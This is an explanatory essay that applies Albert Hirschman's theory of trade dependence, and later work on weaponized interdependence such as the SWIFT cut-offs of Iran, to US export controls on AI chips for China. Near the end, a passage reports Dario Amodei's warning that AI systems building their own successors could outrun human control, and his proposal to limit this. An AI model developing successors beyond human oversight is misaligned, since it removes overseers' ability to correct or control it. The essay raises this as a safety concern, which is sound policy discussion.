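# Hirschman's theory of trade as national power, applied to leverage over AI chips

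## How Nazi Germany turned trade into power, in Hirschman's account

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* is a book by the economist Albert O. Hirschman about how a state can gain power over other states through ordinary commerce. He wrote it in 1941 and 1942, and the University of California Press published it in 1945, with an expanded edition in 1980. Hirschman asks why foreign trade can serve as an instrument of national power and under which conditions it does so best. His main example is Nazi Germany's trade with the small agricultural countries of southeastern Europe. His reasoning does not depend on that example, and later writers have extended it to the hubs of global networks and to the export of chips for artificial intelligence (AI).

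Hirschman (1915–2012) came from a Jewish family in Berlin and left for Paris two months after Hitler took power. He fought for the Spanish Republic, helped refugees escape from Marseille in 1940, and then fled to the United States himself. Alacevich (2024), in *Economic Responses to Nazi Aggression in Europe*, recounts that the research behind the book began before the war. In 1938 the economist John B. Condliffe asked Hirschman to contribute to a conference in Bergen, Norway, on trade policy and peace. One of the resulting papers was a statistical note on the bilateral trade agreements that governments had signed by the hundred since the crash of 1929. Even then, Hirschman did not see such agreements as a natural product of dictatorship. Fascist Italy had been among the last to adopt exchange controls, and Great Britain had done much to spread bilateral deals.

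Hirschman thought that any nation with the right instruments, in the right circumstances, could do what Germany had done with trade. *Revisiting Albert O. Hirschman on Trade and Development*, in American Affairs, treats this point as central to his argument. Alexander Gerschenkron and other economists instead saw German trade policy as an outgrowth of Prussian aggression.

### Supply and influence

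Hirschman distinguished two ways that trade adds to a country's power. One is the supply effect, in which trade brings in goods that raise a country's military potential, such as oil, ores, or grain that frees farm workers for the arms factories. A government that wants to increase this effect will shift its imports toward war materials, build up stocks, and prefer suppliers whose deliveries an enemy cannot cut off. Hirschman criticized the British argument that free trade protects a country from famine in wartime, because it assumed either freedom of the seas or a very large British fleet. Germany could rely on neither, but it could get grain and oil overland from the Danube countries.

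The influence effect is the power a country gains because its partners fear losing their trade with it. Even without war, Hirschman wrote, "foreign trade would lead to relationships of dependence and influence between nations." He traced this to every sovereign state's right to stop trade across its own border, whether by embargo, quota, licence or tariff. A country therefore keeps what it gains from trading with another only as long as the other's government allows. Economists had long called this benefit the gain from trade, and Hirschman observed that it is also the measure of a country's dependence on trade. If Bulgaria is better off by some amount because Germans buy its tobacco, Germany can take that amount away, and a Bulgarian minister will bear this in mind even if no one in Berlin makes a threat.

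A rich country that drives the hardest possible bargain gets a better price but less influence, because its partner has little to lose if the trade stops and so has little reason to obey. A state that trades for power should therefore often be generous, at least at the start. This matters for the historians' dispute discussed later.

Either country can stop trade, so Bulgaria could also have stopped selling to Germany. Trade becomes a source of power when dependence is asymmetric, meaning that stopping it would hurt one side much more than the other. In most of his second chapter, Hirschman explains how such dependence arises and how a government can create it deliberately.

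### What makes a partner dependent

If a stronger country threatens to stop trading with a weaker one, the weaker country can do without the trade or trade with someone else. The stronger country has power to the extent that both are difficult.

How hard it is for a country to do without the trade depends first on how much it gains from it. A poor country that imports machinery it cannot make loses more than one that imports luxuries. Economists usually measure the gain by comparing a settled economy with the trade to a settled one without it, which leaves out the transition between them. Hirschman put much weight on that transition. If Germany stops buying Bulgarian tobacco, the land and people that produced it do not move to other uses overnight, and for a time the loss is far greater than the long-run figure. This period lasts longer when labour and capital are less mobile, as in farming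 countries with one or two export crops.

The harm also falls unevenly inside the country. Those who grow, ship and finance the exports have the most to lose, and they will press their own government to stay on good terms with the buyer. Hirschman called them a "commercial fifth column", after the wartime phrase for people who work for an enemy from within. A stronger country can cultivate such groups by buying from those with the most political influence in the partner country. The influence effect then works through domestic politics, and the stronger country's government may not have to ask for anything.

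How hard it is for a country to replace a trading partner depends above all on that partner's share of its trade. If a country sells a twentieth of its exports to Germany and loses that market, its existing customers may well absorb the goods at a slightly lower price. A country that sells more than half its exports to Germany can't rely on its other customers in this way. The simplest rule for a state that wants influence is therefore to trade with small countries, because trade that is trivial for the large partner can be most of what the small one has.

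In 1938, Germany took 59% of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52% of its imports, but this trade made up only 1.5% of Germany's imports and 1.1% of its exports. The shares differ so much because Germany's total imports were about forty times Bulgaria's total exports. A complete stop in trade would have thrown the Bulgarian economy into crisis, while most Germans would hardly have noticed.

The stronger country can make its share of a partner's trade harder to replace. It can buy goods that few others want, which leaves the partner's producers with few other buyers. It can sell differentiated products, such as machines that run only with the maker's own parts, so that the customer still depends on it long after the first sale. It can also carry the partner's transit trade, meaning its trade with third countries, so that a stoppage cuts off much more than the trade between the two. This is the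 closest the book comes to the network hubs of later theory.

Bilateral clearing, the usual way to pay in German trade with the region, had a similar effect. Under a clearing agreement, a German importer of Bulgarian tobacco paid Reichsmarks into an account in Berlin, and the central bank in Sofia paid the Bulgarian exporter in leva. No gold or foreign currency changed hands. Bulgaria held a claim in Berlin that it could spend only on German goods, so each sale to Germany committed it to a later purchase there. When Germany bought more than it delivered, the claim grew, and Bulgaria had one more reason to keep trading, since a break would have put the unpaid balance at risk.

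### Measuring concentration

Hirschman wanted to know how far small countries had in fact come to rely on one or two partners, and for this he devised an index. Take the percentage of a country's exports that goes to each partner, square each percentage, add up the squares, and take the square root:

C = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A country with a single customer scores 100 on the index. One that sells equal amounts to *n* customers scores 100 divided by the square root of *n*, so five equal customers give 44.7. If one of the five instead buys 59% and the other four buy 10.25% each, the squares are 3,481 and four times 105, which add up to about 3,901, and the score is the square root, 62.5. Squaring gives the large share most of the weight, as the theory requires, because many minor customers are not much help when the main one leaves. Germany bought 59% of Bulgaria's exports in 1938, so Bulgaria's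 export index had to lie between 59 and 72, however the remaining 41% was divided.

Economists took up the measure after the war, and a version without the square root is now a standard gauge of market concentration in antitrust cases. Hirschman used the measure to show how slowly trade concentration falls. After independence, Ireland set out to diversify its imports, but the share of its exports that went to Great Britain fell only slightly, because it is harder for a government to find new foreign buyers than to tell its own importers to buy elsewhere.

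Ernest Liu of Princeton and David Yang of Harvard have recently tested Hirschman's predictions on modern data. According to the Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Their framework measures how much pressure a country could exert by threatening to disrupt trade. It does not measure whether the partners would give way, and the German case shows why that is a separate question.

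### German practice in the 1930s

Hirschman compared his theoretical conditions with what Germany had done and found a close match. Germany paid southeastern European farmers more than the world price. This raised their gain from the trade and, as a side effect, drew land and labour into production too costly to sell anywhere else. Hirschman did not think such premiums were essential. A country can be dependent at ordinary prices if it has no other trading partners to turn to. Some later readers have mistaken the premiums for the whole theory.

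Germany also offered stable purchases at a time when farm prices had collapsed and other industrial countries were shutting out imports. Governments in countries such as Bulgaria and Romania greatly valued a buyer they could rely on from year to year. In return, the region received German weapons, among other things, and its armies then needed German spare parts and ammunition. Germany resisted the growth of local industry as well. A Balkan country with its own factories would have needed fewer German manufactures and could have adapted more easily if trade stopped.

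Jacob Viner, an economist who attended the Bergen conference, wrote in 1940 that most of the Balkan countries were thoroughly satisfied with their German arrangements for the first few years, but that Germany became "a stronger and stronger bargainer" as it took more of their exports. Alacevich finds the same sequence in Hirschman's book, where the weaker country gets favourable terms at first and the gains shift toward the stronger country once it is too late for its partner to withdraw.

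Hirschman warned, however, that German trade policy matching his theory did not prove that Germany had planned it that way. Germany in the 1930s was desperately short of gold and foreign currency, and clearing allowed it to import without either. Officials who only wanted food and raw materials on these terms would have signed much the same contracts with much the same countries. Germany would have gained influence it could use whether or not its officials had sought it.

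### What economic historians found

Historians with access to German archives have since checked parts of this account and found several of them less well supported. The most direct test, of who gained, comes from Ritschl (2001), *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, which uses the secret records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940. If Germany had been using trade policy to extract goods without paying for them, its neighbours' unpaid claims should have grown in those accounts. Ritschl found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. Exploitation generally began with military occupation, and was then on a massive scale.

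This damages Hirschman's theory less than it first appears to, because the influence effect requires only that the weaker country gain from the trade and fear losing that gain. The first half of the theory would lead one to expect small neighbours to do tolerably well out of German trade, as some did until the army arrived. The evidence fits less well with the second half, in which the stronger country uses the weaker one's dependence to turn the terms of trade in its own favour. By 1938 that dependence was about as great as peacetime trade could make it, yet the balances show little sign that Germany had improved its terms. However, clearing accounts record what Germany owed, and political favours do not appear in them.

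Ritschl's findings on the origins of the dependence are harder to reconcile with Hirschman's account. Southeastern Europe depended on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, which was not the result of German policy. In Ritschl's adjusted figures, the regional pattern of trade also resembles that of 1913. If so, much of what Hirschman attributed to Nazi methods was a return to an older pattern of trade, though Germany's influence may have been just as real.

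Stephen Gross raises a different question, about who built Germany's influence. His *Export Empire* describes how businessmen and academics made Germany the Balkan states' largest trading partner between 1918 and 1941, through trade fairs, chambers of commerce, exchange programmes and development projects. His doctoral dissertation, *Imperial Institutions*, follows their network of agents, who trained local merchants and lobbied local governments. Many of these people had wanted a continental economic bloc since the Weimar Republic, before Hitler took power, and preferred it to both free trade and war. This fits Hirschman's doubts about a master plan, and the courted merchants look much like his commercial fifth column. It fits less well with his theory's focus on a government's power to stop trade, because in Gross's account much of the influence came from personal contacts and the legitimacy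 that German businessmen had won among local elites. After 1938 the private organisations lost their freedom to act, helped drive Jewish merchants out of the Balkan trade, and eventually used their expertise to serve the war economy. Vera Asenova's 2014 dissertation on Bulgaria describes a similar shift, from economic benefits in the early 1930s to exploitation by force during the war.

Historians disagree about the supply effect. Alan Milward found that the German war economy was oriented toward western Europe, and Ritschl confirms this, which would make the southeast a secondary source of supply. *Export Empire* holds that access to Balkan resources during the depression enabled Hitler to militarise the German economy and helped make the conquests after 1939 economically possible. Both can be true, because a region that provides a modest share of total supply may still matter a great deal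 in years when a country without foreign currency can buy almost nowhere else.

The events of 1941 do not suggest that trade influence won Germany many political concessions when the stakes were high. Bulgaria joined Germany's alliance in March of that year, but a German army was waiting across the Danube in Romania, so one cannot separate the influence of the tobacco market from that of the troops. Yugoslavia, whose largest trading partner was also Germany, signed on 25 March. Two days later, despite the country's strong commercial reasons to comply, officers in Belgrade overthrew the government that had signed, and Germany invaded on 6 April. Trade influence may have done more to win smaller favours in quieter years, but those are much harder to trace to a cause.

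### Hirschman's self-criticism

The book made little impression on economists at first. Several journals reviewed it, including the *Journal of Economic History* (Fritz Karl Mann, 1946), but trade theories based purely on comparative advantage dominated the field and left little place for power. Scholars of international political economy rediscovered the book in the 1970s. By then it also looked like a forerunner of dependency theory, a school strongest in Latin America, which held that trade with rich countries keeps poor ones subordinate.

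Hirschman was not entirely pleased with this descent. In 1978 he published *Beyond asymmetry*, a critique of his own book that became the preface to its 1980 edition. Among other things, he criticized the remedy he had originally proposed. Since the power to interrupt trade came from national sovereignty, he had wanted to transfer that power from individual nations to an international authority. He now found this unrealistic, and thought he had called for an outside solution because he had never looked for forces inside an unequal relation that might undo it.

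Hirschman named two limits to his theory. The first is that a dependent country may accept hardship rather than yield, because people put up with a great deal when they believe their independence is at stake. His 1945 theory measured power by the loss one side could inflict and assumed that the side with more to lose would yield, but the size of a loss does not determine how a government will respond.

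The second is what Hirschman called a "disparity of attention". Dependence on one large partner is a central fact of a small country's national life, and its politicians and officials will eventually concentrate on loosening it. When trade makes up 59% of one country's exports but only 1.5% of the other's imports, as in the figures above, the first country will assign its most capable people to the problem, while the second will leave it to junior staff. Over time the small country should work harder to escape than the large one works to stop it, so domination tends to erode. American Affairs applies this pattern to the later relation between the United States and China, with the Americans as the distracted party.

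The argument's main weakness as a forecast is that it has no timetable, and Germany's neighbours had less than a decade before the occupations began. It also depends on the dominant country paying little attention to its weaker trading partners. But the German trade fairs, regional institutes and local agents that Gross describes existed to keep people in Germany focused on southeastern Europe, despite the region's small share of German trade.

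## Weaponized interdependence and the exclusion of Iran from SWIFT

By 1978 Hirschman expected dependent countries to free themselves in time. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described a kind of dependence that gets harder to leave as it grows. They argued that most of the world's payments and data pass through a few hubs, and that a government with authority over a hub can use it to watch other countries or shut them out. They were arguing against a liberal view of globalization, associated with Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in which networks have several competing centres and unequal ties even out over time.

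### How hubs form and who can use them

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. In many large networks, a few nodes have a great many ties and the rest have few. Farrell and Newman give several reasons for this. A newcomer is somewhat more likely to link to a node that already has many partners, and in simple models of network growth even a slight preference leads to great inequality. Many services also become more useful as more people use them. Firms at the centre see more of what is going on, so others seek them out to learn. Once a few nodes dominate, a rival with a better product may still fail. A bank that moves to a new messaging system on its own gains little, because the banks it wants to reach are still on the old one.

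Businesses, not governments, designed most of these hubs. They built them to save money, mainly in the United States and other rich countries, whose firms led the latest wave of globalization. Farrell and Newman argue that a government can turn a hub into an instrument of power only if the hub is within its physical or legal reach and the government has laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Where several governments share authority over a hub, they may have to act together.

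Such a government can gather the information that passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could observe every inmate. It can also deny others use of the hub or penalize them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

A government may be able to spy through a network without being able to cut others off from it. American intelligence agencies have drawn heavily on internet traffic that passes through American companies and cables, but Washington has not cut rival countries off from the internet. According to Farrell and Newman, it lacked the legal means to make internet firms do so, and successive administrations thought an open internet served American interests. The contrast with finance is their main evidence that domestic institutions matter as well as a country's place in the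 network. This evidence comes from two cases, which they call a plausibility probe.

### The cut-offs of 2012 and 2018

The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT) is a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks but does not move the money itself. If an Italian refinery buys Iranian oil, its bank sends a SWIFT message that identifies the parties and authorizes the payment, and the banks then settle through accounts they hold with one another. A bank without SWIFT may have money and willing partners, but it has no quick and secure way to send them payment instructions.

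European and American banks founded SWIFT in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by the bank now called Citibank. They put the headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

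Governments first took an interest in SWIFT for its records. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access to them, and SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. SWIFT could not easily refuse because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. For years the Treasury secretly used them to trace terrorist money. Europeans protested when the programme became public, but their governments came to accept it in return for a share of the findings.

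The campaign to expel Iran began outside government. In January 2012 United Against Nuclear Iran, a pressure group led by prominent American diplomats, wrote to SWIFT that Iran was using the system to finance a nuclear weapons programme. The next month the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government sanction SWIFT itself. In March the European Union (EU), under American pressure but also worried about Iran's nuclear programme, banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected them, and its chief executive called the move "an extraordinary and unprecedented step".

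Iran's major banks, including its central bank, lost their normal channel for foreign payments. The effect on Iran's income is hard to isolate, because the EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012 and the United States threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank. Iran found some ways around the ban. For example, Turkey paid for Iranian gas in lira, which Iran used to buy gold. Still, Farrell and Newman report that a return to SWIFT was among Iran's top priorities in the nuclear talks. Under the 2015 agreement, Iran capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, far below weapons grade, gave up most of its enriched uranium and took about two thirds of its centrifuges out of use. Its banks returned to SWIFT in early 2016. Iran's concessions are clearer than any Germany won through trade in the 1930s, although SWIFT was only part of the pressure behind them.

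The United States left the nuclear agreement in May 2018 and again threatened SWIFT with sanctions. This time the EU objected, but SWIFT still cut off key Iranian banks, citing the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman had thought that Washington might have struggled to act in 2012 if Europe had been united in opposition, because SWIFT is based in Europe. In 2018 Washington succeeded without European consent, probably because SWIFT's member banks need access to dollars, and American control over that access gave it leverage over SWIFT. But Iran did not respond as it had before. Beginning in 2019, it exceeded the agreement's limits one after another, which fits Hirschman's later warning about countries that accept hardship rather than yield.

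Britain, France and Germany tried to keep some trade with Iran going through a new company, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges (INSTEX). A European firm that bought Iranian goods would pay a European firm that sold goods to Iran, with a matching arrangement on the Iranian side, so that no money had to cross the border. The German clearing accounts of the 1930s had worked in much the same way. Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, recounts in *Weaponized Interdependence, U.S. Economic Statecraft, and Chinese Grand Strategy* (2024) that INSTEX processed a single transaction before its founders disbanded it. He explains that a European firm could keep dollars out of a deal with Iran and still be punished with the loss of its access to American finance. Hardly any firm would take that risk, so INSTEX offered Iran little beyond humanitarian goods, which Washington already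 permitted.

### From pairs of countries to positions in a network

Germany's leverage over Bulgaria came from its own purchases of Bulgarian goods. American leverage over Iran in 2012 came from Iran's trade with other countries. After decades of American sanctions, the United States bought almost nothing from Iran, so a measure of Iran's trade with each partner would have shown no American leverage.

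Farrell and Newman keep the core of the influence effect, in which one side can withdraw something that the other would miss far more. (They credit the idea of dependence between two countries to Keohane and Nye, who wrote three decades after Hirschman.) Germany had to buy Bulgaria's tobacco year after year to gain influence there, whereas the United States had to offer Iran nothing, because the benefit it could take away came from the thousands of other banks on the network. Hirschman could also assume that any sovereign government could stop trade at its own border. A hub often belongs to a private organisation, perhaps in another country, so legal authority and domestic institutions matter much more in Farrell and Newman's theory. The panopticon effect has no real counterpart in Hirschman's book.

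Hirschman came close to the idea of a hub in his remarks on transit trade and on British naval bases, which gave Britain control over sea routes that other countries' trade had to use. Britain also had financial hubs. Ford, drawing on the historian Nicholas Mulder, describes how Britain used London's central place in commerce to monitor and restrict other countries' trade during the First World War.

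Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network for a bargaining advantage. By this definition, the actor has the advantage before it cuts anyone off, as with Hirschman's influence effect.

Farrell and Newman think that hubs can eventually lose their power. The more often a government uses one against other countries, the more reason those countries have to build alternatives. The greatest danger for Washington would be the defection of its European allies, who control some hubs and could build others. Some markets, such as oil, have no hub because they have so many buyers and sellers that no single point controls the trade.

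### Measuring the power to harm

Hirschman's index measured how much a country traded with each partner, but not how well it could replace one. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) set out to calculate this in *Economic Power in International Trade*. They used a 2022 table of who buys what from whom, covering 80 economies with 50 industries each, and simulated a break in trade between each of the 3,160 pairs of economies.

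In the model, buyers turn to their remaining suppliers of the same input, and sellers to their remaining customers, in proportion to what they already trade with each. Prices stay fixed. In the main version, 10% of the forbidden trade continues, and 30% of the rest is not replaced. Factories can only partly make up for a shortage of one input with more of another, so they produce less and their own customers run short.

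The model then gives each country's loss as a share of its own economic activity. If countries A and B lose shares *a* and *b*, the asymmetry between them is

H = (a − b) / (a + b)

In a break between countries A and B, A's loss minus B's, divided by the sum of the two, is 0 when both lose equally and close to 1 when A bears almost all of the damage. In a break between China and the United States, China would lose 1.37% of its economic activity and the United States 0.56%, which gives 0.81 divided by 1.93, or 0.42. Most relationships are more lopsided. In the median pair, the weaker side loses 4.4 times as much as the stronger. In a break between Mexico and the United States, Mexico would lose 10.9% and the United States 0.6%. The United States is stronger than all 79 of its partners, and China is stronger than all of its partners except the United States.

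Size explains much of this, as Hirschman's advice to trade with small countries would suggest. A lost dollar is a smaller share of a larger economy, and the larger economy is stronger in 94% of pairs. But when one economy is at most twice as big as the other, the smaller is stronger 23% of the time. South Korea's economy is a third larger than Australia's, but its factories need Australian coal, gas and ores, and it would lose more than Australia if trade between them stopped.

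A pair's trade balance has little effect on which country is stronger. The country with the surplus is the stronger side in 54% of pairs, and removing a pair's imbalance typically moves the asymmetry by only 0.01. This is because a lost sale and a lost purchase tend to do about equal damage.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil also compared their measure with past sanctions. Of 36 decisions to start restricting trade between 1998 and 2022, 32 were made by the side that was stronger by that measure. In a separate database, the sanctioning side was stronger in 170 of 185 episodes. The United States and China are stronger than nearly every other country, so this result was expected for them, but the other countries were also the stronger side in 16 of their 19 decisions. These counts are evidence about who uses sanctions, but they don't measure whether the targets gave way.

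One of the four exceptions is China's action against Japan in 2010, the year of their dispute over rare-earth shipments. The model makes China very slightly the weaker side. This points to a limitation of any measure that covers whole economies, which is that it can miss a single input that only one country makes. The model treats all suppliers within an industry as interchangeable. If a carmaker spends 10% of its input budget on electronics, and 1% of its electronics spending goes to a chip available only from a country it can no longer trade with, the model's main settings imply that its supply of electronics falls by 0.27% and the efficiency of its inputs as a whole by about 0.03%, when in reality it may be unable to finish any cars.

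SWIFT would be just as hard to find in such a table, because banks pay very little for its messages compared with the value of the trade that depends on them. In Foreign Affairs, Edward Fishman ties this kind of leverage to near-monopoly, as with the dollar, which is part of nearly 90% of foreign exchange transactions.

In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger model how a dominant state uses its ability to cause harm. The state combines threats across many economic relationships, so that a firm or government that refuses one demand loses several of them at once. Targets will accept higher prices, trade restrictions or political concessions as long as these harm them less than refusing would. The dominant state can also choose demands that add to its future power. European firms faced a combined threat of this kind over INSTEX, because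 a sale to Iran could have lost them their American business.

### Mirages and rival chokepoints

Even a near-monopoly may give less leverage than it seems to. Dallas argues in *Rethinking Export Controls* that governments often look for chokepoints by market share alone. This works if production runs in a straight line from one stage to the next, and if the target needs the final product to reach its goal. Otherwise the chokepoint may be what he calls a "mirage". The target might redesign the product, as Tesla did during the car industry's chip shortage by rewriting its software within weeks to run on chips that were easier to get. Or it might reach the same goal in another way. For example, a Chinese company that cannot import advanced chips may be able to train its AI model in a data centre abroad.

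Mark Dallas, a professor at Union College, compares two Chinese companies under US export controls, the telecommunications firm Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. American firms held around 90% of the market for important tools that each company needed. Huawei's revenue fell 29% in 2021, partly because suppliers of chip-design software could withdraw their licences at once. SMIC's quarterly revenue more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Its machines were already installed, and Chinese customers who had lost foreign suppliers turned to it. Dallas expected the two companies' fortunes to reverse over time, because Huawei could move into other products and SMIC could not.

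He does think some chokepoints are real. Google's Android system is very hard to replace because its millions of users and app developers depend on one another. SWIFT has a similar network, so the objection does little to weaken Farrell and Newman's original cases. It matters more for supply chains, where a large market share doesn't always come with such a network.

In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the EU and, increasingly, China could make much use of hubs. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), they argue that the United States must now defend itself against other countries' chokepoints. They date the change to June 2025, when Washington announced a "framework deal" with China. Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025) cites a speech from the same month in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered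 the market" for rare earths. Farrell and Newman also think the Trump administration is badly suited to making the shift they call for.

Ford thinks China has been building such positions deliberately. He argues that the agreements in its Belt and Road programme of foreign infrastructure projects tie each partner to China more than they connect the partners with one another. If he is right, China's approach is closer to German trade policy in the 1930s, as Hirschman described it, than to the growth of SWIFT, whose founders were trying to avoid dependence on a rival bank.

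## US controls on AI chips for China, and the case for selling instead

The chips that train and run large AI models come from a supply chain that private firms built to save money, much as banks built SWIFT. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips in California with software from a handful of mostly American suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of them in Taiwan. Chip factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML builds those machines.

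Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each stage of the AI supply chain using the antitrust version of Hirschman's index, which runs up to 10,000. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000. Advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, scores 8,100 because one firm does about 90% of it. Cloud computing scores 1,410, and the use of leading AI models about 1,150. Dallas's warning about market share applies less to the most concentrated stages, because chipmakers have few or no ready substitutes for them. Akimitsu adds that each input is a small part of the final product's cost, so the danger for buyers is losing the input rather than paying more for it. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, put computer chips in the same class as Chilean nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives in the First World War and could no longer get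 after a British blockade.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain foreign-made goods if the manufacturer used American technology or software, or equipment derived from them. Every leading chip factory does so, and the seller of an advanced AI chip may therefore need a licence from Washington even for a sale from Taiwan to Shanghai that involves no American company and would not normally fall under American law. A factory that ignored the rule would risk losing its American tools. The rule gives the US government the legal reach that Farrell and Newman thought a state needs to exploit a hub.

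### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips, and many of the tools for making them, to China. A year later it tightened the limits and extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell to China.

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to the Associated Press's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already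 said on television that the aim was to sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted to the American technology stack". Chinese officials, angered by the word "addicted", told companies not to buy the H20.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The next month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The chips first had to pass through the United States for testing, where they incurred a 25% tariff. The US government reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy them, but the Chinese government advised against it. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*,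 Chinese officials worried that chips routed through American territory might contain hidden vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the official in charge of US export controls told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China*.

Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power for AI. They could rent it from data centres in other countries, which US rules largely permitted, or buy smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. One company under investigation is Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. According to *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), Megaspeed changed owners three weeks after the 2023 rules and signed up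 the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer. It then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips without a licence, because on paper it was Singaporean. Huang told the Senate that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026.

The current rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed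 by the length of the numbers it works with. About 760 H200s would reach it. A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after receiving its chips. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have their products made at foreign factories. But it leaves a large gap, because Chinese companies can still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out.

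### Supply against influence

Hirschman never discussed a case like this one, but his two effects can be applied to it, and here they conflict. If American firms sell chips to China, Chinese companies come to rely on something that Washington could later withhold, which is the influence effect. But the chips also add to China's military potential, which gives China the supply effect. Withholding them denies China that supply but gives up the influence that continued trade would bring. Germany had no such dilemma in the Balkans, because the food and ores it bought there made it stronger and the purchases also gave it influence. It sold weapons to its neighbours, but none of them could become a serious rival.

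Jensen Huang argued for selling in 2025, saying that the United States is better off if China depends on American-designed chips than if it has none. In his December 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, led a camp in Washington that took a similar view and, according to Phenomenal World, regarded the controls as largely ineffective and a waste of potential revenue.

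Supporters of selling argue that without Nvidia, Chinese companies would buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which could spend the revenue on better chips. Once the companies had rewritten their software for those chips, Washington would lose its leverage over them. If Nvidia instead sold them chips somewhat behind its best, it would keep both the customers and its lead. Supporters can also point to DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled investors in January 2025, because its makers either did not need restricted chips or got them despite the controls. However, the model's success does not show how much more DeepSeek could have done with an unlimited supply.

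Those who want to deny China chips care mainly about the supply effect. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the AI developer Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Selling has another drawback when chips are scarce. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* that each chip sold to China is one fewer for American firms.

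Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that denying China chips could give the United States time to make AI safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he warned that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors and that this could outrun people's ability to control them. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning getting AI systems to act as intended, could greatly reduce the danger. But an American slowdown would let Chinese developers catch up. He had told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if export controls put the United States two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on safety.

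*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legal speed limits on AI development, including limits to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while "holding the line on export controls". If the controls work as he hopes, they gain time even if Beijing never concedes anything, but China would have to want the safety agreements. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, both have money at stake in this dispute.

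### How well the trade fits Hirschman's conditions

The case for selling is close to Hirschman's reasoning, so his conditions are a fair test of it. It meets them best in software. Nvidia's customers write their programs with CUDA, its programming system, and switching to another maker's chips means rewriting and testing a lot of code. CUDA therefore ties customers to Nvidia much as the need for spare parts tied Balkan armies to Germany. But this tie has weakened. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips for both training and everyday use, according to Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*.

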